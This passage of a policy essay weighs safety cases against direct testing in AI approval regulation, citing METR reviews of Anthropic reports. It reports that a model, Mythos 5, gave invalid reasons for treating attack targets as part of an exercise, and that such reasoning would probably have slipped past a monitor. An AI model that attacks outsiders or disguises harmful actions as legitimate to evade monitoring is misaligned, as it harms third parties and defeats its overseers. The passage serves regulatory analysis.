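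Critics could object that a safety case hides the reliance on tests. A claim that a model has no strong hidden abilities sounds like a considered judgment, even though most of its support will come from evaluations, perhaps the same ones the agency was reluctant to trust on their own. In a long document with dozens of claims, officials may not notice that one doubtful test supports ten of them. Relying on a written case would also give developers with good writers an advantage over those with good engineers.

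The objection is right that a safety case still depends on evaluations, but it can make that dependence explicit. The agency could require each applicant to list the claims that would fail if a given evaluation turned out to be wrong. For Dunmere, the claim that its agent will not attack outsiders would fail. The claims that the company could detect an attack and switch the agent off might survive if they rested on drills and audits. Officials could then decide whether the surviving claims were enough for a limited release.

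Even the remaining claims may depend on how the model behaves. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding from a separate incident that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the model, because such reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Dunmere would have to test its monitoring on an agent that gives such reasons, and that test is itself an evaluation.

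Outsiders would often be unable to check the agency's reading of the argument. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

An agency would also need a rule for a case that is badly argued but probably right. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues faulted the reasoning but still thought the conclusion likely. A reviewer can simply publish both opinions, but an agency has to grant or refuse the license.

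Under approval regulation, the developer has to prove that its model is safe, so the agency would normally refuse a license when the argument is weak, and a model that was probably harmless would stay off the market. If the agency granted the license because its own experts believed the model was safe, developers would learn that a weak argument is good enough. Refusal is easier to defend when the agency can name the claim that failed, because the developer then knows which evidence to improve and a court can check whether officials overlooked supporting evidence.
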